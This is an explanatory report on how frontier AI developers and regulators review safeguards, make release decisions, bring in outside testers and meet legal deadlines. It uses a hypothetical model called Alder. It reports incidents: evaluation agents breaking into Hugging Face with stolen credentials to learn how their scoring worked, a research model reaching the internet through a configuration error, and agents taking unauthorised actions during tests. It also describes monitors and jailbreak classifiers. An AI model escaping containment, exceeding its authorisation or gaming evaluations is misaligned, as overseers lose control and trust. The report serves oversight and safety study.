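Developers can also replay old attacks after a quick retraining to check whether the classifier still catches them, since learning a new jailbreak can make it forget an earlier one. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a classifier on each new kind of jailbreak, then retested it on familiar prompts and found little forgetting with the paper's method. The classifier needed only two updates for simple attacks based on fixed templates and more for complex attacks.

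Retraining a safeguard can also make it block more harmless requests. In Anthropic's test of rapid response, the retrained classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought it could reduce these errors by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

### Why the calendar comes back

A developer could repair every jailbreak it hears about and still have inadequate safeguards. Suppose Alder's safeguards are meant to stop a novice who needs three months of advice. A year later, tests show that Alder can write a complete and usable plan in one afternoon. The developer has fixed all 40 reported jailbreaks, most within a week, but a week is now far too long. The reports would not have revealed this, because they covered only ways past the safeguards and didn't reassess what the safeguards had to achieve.

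The AI Security Institute advises developers to plan to reassess regularly whether their safeguards still meet the requirements, and to improve their methods as better practices develop. In its 2025 report, Anthropic committed to reviewing the whole argument for its safeguards at least once a year. It also listed changes to watch for between reviews, including shorter attacks, jailbreaks selling for more than the bounty pays, and more potential attackers. If such a change could seriously weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer had 30 days to investigate and act. More frequent Risk Reports have since replaced this annual review.

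A scheduled review can also find places where safeguards aren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report. A bounty for jailbreaking the protected product would not have exposed the problem, because the contractors' chats had no biological classifier to bypass. In 2025 Anthropic planned to keep an inventory of its deployed models and check which safeguards covered them. With a complete inventory that included contractors' access, Anthropic should have found the gap in much less than eleven months.

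### Product changes that reopen the question

Some changes shouldn't wait for the next review. Anthropic's 2025 report required the Responsible Scaling Officer to reconsider the safeguards before the company released a significantly different model, put an existing model into a new kind of product or offered a form of access that made safeguards harder to enforce, such as fine-tuning. For Alder, the main cases would be these:

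| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | Harmful text can enter or leave through a web page, file or program that the classifiers don't read | The whole system, with attacks that arrive through the tool |
| Longer context (the amount of text the model can read at once) | Attackers have more room to hide a request or to add examples of the model complying | Old jailbreaks at the new maximum length, and whether the classifiers read all of it |
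| Fine-tuning by customers | A customer can train away the model's refusals | The classifiers and account rules, on a model that no longer refuses |
| A new access tier | Approved users skip some safeguards, and so does anyone who steals their keys | The vetting, the protection of keys and the monitoring of exempt accounts |
| A new app or partner platform | Some safeguards may be missing or set up differently | The same attacks on every route to the model |

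One of the attacks that Peng and colleagues tested fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers, and their modified version adds more examples. A classifier that held up when Alder could process 50 pages might therefore fail when Alder can process 500. This risk is easy to overlook because longer context looks like a convenience for people with long documents.

New tools and longer context can make a model more capable. If they do, the developer should repeat the capability evaluation before retesting the safeguards.

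## How release decisions are made

A few people at the company read a model's test results and decide whether to release it, often while it is still unclear what the model can do and a launch date is approaching. Safety frameworks therefore specify who makes the decision and what they must read first. Developers wrote these rules mainly for public releases, but several of their hardest decisions in 2026 concerned models that no customer had used yet.

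### Who decides, and on which documents

At Anthropic, the main document is the Risk Report. The company's specialists draft it, and colleagues review it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the reviewers' comments, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission, after making the decision.

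Some releases fall between reports, but the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant decisions about development and deployment whenever they arise.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see each Risk Report without redactions. Until July 2026 the company promised this access to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group to protect sensitive information as the company grew. This access is a useful check, because some of those employees probably know the tests well enough to notice if a report understates a bad result. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can take a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a member of the board.

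According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reviews the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports and may then recommend approving deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

Google requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its main thresholds, called "critical capability levels". In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm, and requires a risk assessment but no safety case. At either kind of level, Google can't release the model until "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. If new evidence after release materially changes a safety case, the same reviewers review it again.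 Google doesn't say who they are, so an outsider can't tell whether a senior safety committee or a product executive decides.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Risk Report, with internal comments | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk assessment, plus a safety case at a critical capability level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An unnamed "governance function" |
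| Further oversight | Board and trust, usually after the decision | A board committee | Legal, compliance and safety reviews |
| What a model that helps novices with known biological weapons needs | Protections at least as strong as those of 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment | An acceptable remaining risk before external deployment, and adequate security for the weights |
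| If a rival sells a similar model with weaker safeguards | May argue that its own model adds little risk, with the approval of the board and the trust | May adjust its requirements on four conditions | May count the rival's model as a reason that its own adds little risk |

At all three companies, the people who decide on a release work for a business that earns money from it. This is hard to avoid, since only senior people have the authority to stop a launch, but it makes the written record important. If Alder's safety team recommends another month of testing and the leadership overrules it, a board committee can't ask why unless someone has told it about the recommendation.

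### When a competitor releases a similar model

In the earlier worked example, novices caused an expected 220 deaths a year with an unprotected Alder and 55 with a protected one. Suppose a rival sells Rowan, an equally capable model with no biology safeguards. Novices can use Rowan instead, so the expected total is 220 whatever Alder's developer does, and removing Alder's safeguards adds no expected deaths. But Rowan's developer can say the same about Alder. If both companies reason this way, neither model has safeguards, and expected deaths are 165 a year higher than if both did.

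Marginal risk analysis compares the risks with and without one company's model. The best argument for allowing it comes from Anthropic, which says that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following by itself.

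Anthropic's board and the trust must approve the Risk Report themselves when a major reason for going ahead is that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. If Anthropic relies partly on this marginal-risk argument and considers the industry's overall risk high, the report must compare its models and protections with competitors' and explain how that comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is low.

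OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Some of those conditions would be easy to meet in Alder's case. With Rowan on sale, dropping Alder's safeguards adds no expected deaths, and almost any safeguard is more protective than none. Public acknowledgement would probably restrain the developer most, because customers, journalists and governments could object.

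Google compares its models with other developers' as part of its ordinary assessment. Its reviewers may consider whether another public model has the same capability and weaker protections, and Google doesn't promise to announce publicly when this affects the result. Reviewers may also accept security for the model's weights that falls short of the level Google recommends, if it at least matches the protection other developers give to similar models. Google argues that its recommendations help society only if all relevant developers follow them. This is largely true of the risk that someone copies a known weapon with a chatbot's help, but less so if Google's model is better than its rivals'. Reviewers under commercial pressure may also be too ready to call two models similar.

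Two of Anthropic's commitments about competitors could instead lead it to delay models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

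A third commitment applies more widely. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a release. Of the three commitments, only this one would apply to a model like Alder, which is dangerous in biology but can't automate AI research.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody can rule out

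Developers often have to make release decisions before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. The cautious rule is to apply safeguards as though it has, unless the evidence shows it hasn't. A developer can follow this rule without believing the model is probably dangerous.

Suppose the tests leave a 15% chance that Alder has the dangerous capability. If it does, an unprotected Alder would add 178 expected deaths a year, as in the earlier example. Assume it would add none otherwise. The expected addition is then

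0.15 × 178 ≈ 27 deaths a year,

which exceeds the developer's limit of 20. Alder would need safeguards as soon as the chance rose above 20/178, or about 11%. A developer that waited until it thought the danger more likely than not would be accepting over four times its own limit.

Anthropic applied the cautious rule to Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. In one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, though a written plan is far from a weapon. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed its threshold for helping novices, but it concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4. It did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

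Anthropic then had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the next set of protections in its policy. The protections against misuse included classifiers, controls on who could be exempt from them, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat monitoring. Products open to the general public had to pass intensive red-teaming, while internal use and use by sufficiently trusted customers required a combination of access controls and monitoring. ASL-3 also included stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic checked separately whether Opus 4 needed the level above ASL-3 and concluded that it did not. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, kept the ordinary protections.

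Waiting for better evidence would not have helped much. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners started a month after the release. Its results appeared the following February and still left it unclear how much language models help novices. Anthropic already had classifiers that refused few harmless requests, so the drawbacks of acting on its suspicion were modest.

The security half of the decision is easier to criticise. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed its policy so that ASL-3 no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger in biology came from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable if an insider keeps or sells one copy, but less convincing if the insider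 publishes the weights, because anyone could then get the model without safeguards and Anthropic could not repair it. Narrowing the standard shortly before first having to meet it also makes it look less demanding to outsiders.

Deciding to apply safeguards also doesn't guarantee that they run everywhere. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's coverage of contractors' chats began that same month.

Another weakness of the cautious rule is that once a developer has applied the safeguards, it has less reason to find out whether the model needed them, so "cannot rule out" may become the answer for every later model. This matters little for the threshold the safeguards already cover. But the developer still has to decide whether each new model has reached the next threshold, where the same answer can have much more serious consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI had to pause part of its research because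 it could not rule out that a model had reached that threshold.

### An evaluation that became an attack

The events leading to that decision began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation. Its AI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

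According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its systems were responsible.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the model involved as unreleased. A review before public release would therefore have come too late, however strict it was. The people at risk were not customers, and no customer had misused the model.

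Capability evaluations can be risky because testers have to draw out a model's full ability to find out how dangerous it is. In biology the immediate risk is fairly small, because somebody still has to carry out any dangerous plan the model writes. In cybersecurity the model can carry out the attack itself if the test environment has a flaw, so the developer needs strong containment before testing shows whether it is necessary.

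OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also began requiring stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and arranged its networks so that one compromised program would not be enough to reach the internet.

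### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, while OpenAI was still making these changes, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI could not rule this out, so it treated the model as Critical as a precaution. It had made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent a year earlier, but at the High level in biology. Critical models need safeguards during development too, so this time the precaution immediately affected OpenAI's own researchers.

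OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company applied its strictest security requirements to all work involving Astra and to all other cyber work. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, though it had previously decided to do this only for training and evaluation. Work that didn't meet the requirements stopped, and much of it was still paused on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to new environments first.

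The monitoring starts with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

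OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic estimates that its latest misuse classifiers add about 1%. The systems do different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why uncertainty is a greater burden at the Critical level. Wrongly suspecting a model of High capability inconveniences some biologists, and wrongly suspecting it of Critical capability also slows the developer's own research.

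OpenAI made two other decisions that month because of the Astra evidence and the Hugging Face incident together. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run while it tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards on a smaller scale. That run restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

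Additional evaluations then confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, which OpenAI announced on 1 September. The cautious rule worked in this case. If OpenAI had waited for that result before strengthening its protections, it would have kept Astra for another 25 days in environments it considered inadequate for a Critical model.

Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access planned over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Despite the Critical result, OpenAI sold most of Astra's capabilities and relied on refusals and access controls to withhold the rest.

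### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model still in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account of the incident. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, says that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. It adds that the research model had contacted an outside chatbot and that OpenAI's monitoring system caught it. This was an improvement on July, when Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, but OpenAI's barriers had failed again.

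During that pause, on 28 September, news outlets reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU attributed the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

This decision was based on an alignment test, not a capability threshold or a weakness in the safeguards against misuse. Even when given a legitimate task, such a model might do things the user had not permitted. A red team looking for jailbreaks could miss this fault, because it tests whether the model gives harmful help to people who ask for it. A capability evaluation could also miss it, since the model may be no more capable than one already on sale.

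OpenAI's 2025 framework would not clearly have required the decision. The closest subjects, acting autonomously for long periods and undermining safeguards, were among its "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations. OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a product that met no published threshold for being held back. But outsiders had no way to predict the decision and have no published standard for judging whether a repaired version is ready.

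In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it wanted a broader approach that covered training as well as deployment.

### Reviews before anyone outside uses the model

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration because new and unexpected behaviour can appear at each level of capability.

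Six weeks later the company introduced Control Room, a system that can halt research work centrally. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. If OpenAI regards the aviation standard as a distant goal, many of these cases presumably fall well short of it. Even so, somebody now has to write down why a job is safe enough, and the researcher needs approval before starting it.

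Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the order, but under the targets OpenAI set in August, up to an hour could pass between the system finding a problem and staff stopping the work. The monitoring model can now send the stop order itself, which should be much faster in clear cases. If Control Room fails, it blocks all the requests it controls until it is working again.

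On 18 November OpenAI described how its protections change as a model moves from research to employee use and then to release. The table combines OpenAI's outline with IT之家's summary.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main concern | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed environments, with no live internet for frontier training | Escape from the environment | Sandboxes with limited permissions, virtual machines, network barriers |
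| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Getting around security limits, leaking data | Alignment tests, system-level protections, live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and their tasks | Misuse and misalignment at scale | Safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring |

Internal deployment is riskier than public release in one respect, even though fewer people use the model. When an employee uses Alder, it might be able to read the developer's private messages or change the code that trains the next model, which it can't do for an ordinary customer. OpenAI has more control over its employees than over the public, but the model can also do more damage inside the company. A separate review at this stage is therefore sensible even if the model will face a strict review before release.

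Google also reviews some internal uses. When a model reaches one of the company's capability levels for AI research or misalignment, Google's reviewers must find the remaining risk acceptable before any high-risk internal deployment. Google doesn't require this for misuse capabilities such as biology, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to manage the risk from its own staff. That seems reasonable for a few vetted researchers, though it relies on Google's security to keep everyone else out.

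### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced two delays. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. It had also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers could keep using the current models.

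*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and security, which it had decided were not yet good enough for the next generation of models. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about pretraining.

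No test of the new model could have caused it either, because the model did not exist yet. Anthropic had to judge how capable the model was likely to be and whether its protections would be ready. This is the earliest point at which a developer can act, and acting then helps security because there are no weights to steal yet. But the evidence is at its weakest, because the developer has to extrapolate from older models.

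Anthropic used the delay to set up computing systems that protect model weights better. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running frontier models to projects such as alignment. These changes make the delay more convincing than waiting alone would be, because a developer that started six weeks late with the same staff and security would face the same risks in January.

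Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be a large commercial sacrifice, but it slows capabilities only modestly. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in one of the earlier examples, it grows about 1.4-fold in six weeks, well below the fourfold increase that Anthropic's old policy allowed between full assessments.

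*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, while the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and doubts that setting a good example for other companies justifies racing them. Amodei answers the more general criticism by arguing that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also wants laws to set the pace of development, including laws that make testing mandatory.

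In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in its policy that it might pause even when its commitments about competitors did not require it to. This lets the company act early on weak evidence. It also gives outsiders fewer commitments to hold the company to, because people who can order a pause on their own judgment can usually end it on their own judgment too.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next one

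In the same announcement, Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model may help with research on future models. Scripps News describes the waiting period as part of an effort to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve their successors without human intervention. Under its July policy, by contrast, the company could use a riskier internal model during the 30 days it had to publish an analysis.

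If Alder's successor Birch had a hidden fault, such as a tendency to skip safety checks in code, a release review in October might catch it. But if Birch had been writing training code since July, it could already have passed the fault on to the next model. Delaying that work gives the developer a chance to find the fault while only Birch has it.

Two weeks is long enough for the quicker capability tests, but too short for a full round of expert red-teaming or a controlled trial. That may be acceptable, because the main worry at this stage is what the model does by itself, which a developer can check with many automated tests. The short period is more worrying if the model can recognise a test, because two weeks of good behaviour might then be weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

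If new models keep arriving about every two months, the wait would keep each one out of research for nearly a quarter of its time as the company's newest model. A developer in a close race will be tempted to shorten the wait or exempt small updates. The length of the wait matters less than how the developer responds when testers find a problem. If they discover on day 13 that Birch hides its mistakes, the developer should keep it out of research until someone has fixed the problem and tested the model again, even if that takes two months.

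## Outside testers and legal deadlines

Most of the evidence behind a release decision comes from tests that the developer ran or paid for. Outside evaluators can check that evidence, and governments can require some of it by law. How useful the evaluators' checks are depends on which version of the model they get, how long they have it, and whether they can retest it after the developer makes repairs.

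### Which version, and for how long

UK AISI asks developers for a helpful-only version of each model for capability tests. It also asks for the version they plan to deploy, so that it can test the safeguards with the classifiers, account rules and tools set up as they will be for customers. It wants to be able to fine-tune the model and switch its safeguards on and off, too.

Testers also need to talk to the developer's engineers, who know which prompts and tools get the most out of the model. UK AISI wants to see the company's own results too, so that it can calibrate its tests. It also seeks protections, such as a guarantee that the developer won't log its questions, because the developer could then train the next model on them, even by accident.

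Because time before a release is short, UK AISI designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", a similar model that is available earlier. That would give testers more time, but nobody has settled how similar the two models need to be.

Documented periods of access run from a few days to about a month. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the institute ran 122 cyber tests on agents powered by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to METR's publications list, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR published the results in March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from internal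 AI agents at four companies between 16 February and 16 March.

The institute found a serious problem within four days. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took actions that nobody had authorised, and some of those actions reached real people and systems outside the test. The institute identified no resulting harm. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, so the results are a poor guide to how these models behave for ordinary customers.

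Unauthorised actions in 8% of runs are easy to find in a test of that size. Rarer ones are not. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance that 122 independent runs all miss it is

0.99¹²² ≈ 0.29.

In a few days, testers can also run a question set on Alder or replay old jailbreaks against a new classifier. They can't complete a full round of expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial in that time, and they probably can't wait for a repair and test it. The four rounds of attack and repair before the launch of ChatGPT agent took up to eleven weeks.

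### Three weeks inside OpenAI

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

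The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI later told METR and Redwood that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. When the two organisations published their findings on 22 October, they said they had not verified the fixes.

These repairs are therefore reported but unconfirmed. A repair is confirmed only when someone who didn't make it has tried to get past it and failed. Developers can sincerely believe a repair works when it blocks only the exact attack they were shown. OpenAI may well have fixed everything it said it had, and it had good reason to, since the pilot began on the day it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

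The doubt grows with the number of repairs. Suppose outside testers report eight flaws in Alder's monitoring and each repair has a 95% chance of working. If the repairs succeed or fail independently, the chance that all eight work is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66,

so there is about one chance in three that at least one flaw remains.

Confirming a repair should take much less time than finding the flaw, because the testers already have an attack that worked. They could replay it in hours and spend another day or two on variations. Alder's developer could invite the testers for 18 days, then for another three once its engineers had finished the repairs. Without the second visit, outsiders know more about the old system than about the one in use. The difference could be large in OpenAI's case, because the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they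 worked.

The public also learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they could in some earlier evaluations. Future agreements could require a public list of the repairs that evaluators have confirmed. Such a list would reveal very little, whereas a detailed account of the flaws could help attackers.

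Anthropic promised better terms in September. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), embedded evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could remove sensitive information. It could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI made a similar commitment that month, after its pilot had ended, so the pilot's terms did not violate that commitment.

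Outside reviews can also arrive late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so a review that takes two or three months may appear shortly before the next report. It can still improve that report, but it comes too late to influence most decisions based on the one it reviewed.

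METR's *November 2025 progress report* also describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, periodically and on METR's own schedule, instead of one model at a time. This should catch risks from internal models that evaluators would miss if they only tested models at release. Companies would still have to agree to take part.

### What the law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other adequate way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce them by demanding information or access,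 or by ordering a recall.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets out two levels of assessment. Developers run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their frameworks. A trigger can be a date, an amount of computing, a stage of development or a change in the model's users or tools. Developers also carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the risk again from the beginning. Most company frameworks instead let the developer decide whether to reassess after a repair.

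A developer must repeat the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing that change. In the earlier example, if the laboratory software materially changed what Alder could do, the developer would have had to reassess the model before connecting it to the software in March. The better prompts that appeared on a forum in May could also require a new assessment, within a "reasonable" time. The Code lets developers reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate, which saves effort but can carry over old mistakes.

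For its most capable models, a developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, among other exceptions.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

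| Rule | Trigger | Interval or deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers following the Code | Release, a material change, or evidence that undermines the risk assessment | Before release of a model or deliberate change; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
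| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Report at or before release | The public | $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 53 | The calendar | Framework review every year; summaries of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The public for the framework; the state's Office of Emergency Services for the summaries | $1 million per violation |
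| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The calendar, or a safety incident | Framework review every year; incident reports within 72 hours | The public for the framework; the state for incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

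Of these rules, only the EU's come close to specifying when a developer must reassess a model, but the developer still chooses the triggers for the lighter tests and is the first to judge whether a change is "material". The Code sets quality standards for full evaluations and calls for independent evaluators to take part, with exceptions. It does not specify how many hours a red team must spend on a repaired classifier or what result counts as a pass.

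SB 53 can affect testing indirectly, because California can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If Alder's developer writes that it will rerun its biology tests every six months, missing a round could be a violation. This makes specific promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise only to rerun tests "as appropriate", which is unlikely to lead to a penalty.

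Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi takes this as evidence that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". A company might reasonably keep two so that it can try out an ambitious commitment before making it legally binding, but California can then enforce only the less ambitious document. Developers can also write a single document for several laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how, drawing mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53.

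The American penalties are small for the companies involved. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to KTVU, and a $1 million fine is about 0.001% of that. Bad publicity would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

Faster progress also makes fixed legal intervals less effective, as happened with Anthropic's old six-month limit. KTVU reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. The EU's other triggers can bring an assessment forward, but the yearly framework reviews in California and New York don't become more frequent when progress speeds up.

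### Britain's voluntary system

Britain has one of the best-known government testing bodies, but no law requires companies to use it. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that this body already got pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. As of early August, according to eWeek, the government had not committed to making tests mandatory.

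The voluntary system has produced a lot of useful work, including repeated tests of OpenAI's safeguards, and companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator. UK AISI has warned that the science of evaluation is too new for its tests to certify a system as safe. A legal requirement to pass its tests could make the results look more conclusive than they are.

The system's weakness is that a company can decline to take part, or offer the institute a week when it needs a month. A law could require a minimum period of access and time for a retest without treating a good result as a certificate. The law would also have to define what testers receive. eWeek points out that lawmakers would need to decide whether the tests cover only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. The base model alone would be of little use for safeguard tests.

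The United States also relied on voluntary access in 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models* describes a June executive order that called for developers to give the government access to their models but did not require them to seek approval before releasing them.

### Amodei's proposals

In June, Anthropic's chief executive went much further, calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's accompanying framework proposed a risk report at least every six months. The proposed rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

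The essay that Amodei published on 30 November sets out five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them as follows:

- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
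- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless its safety measures had improved to match. The essay proposes no values for these thresholds.

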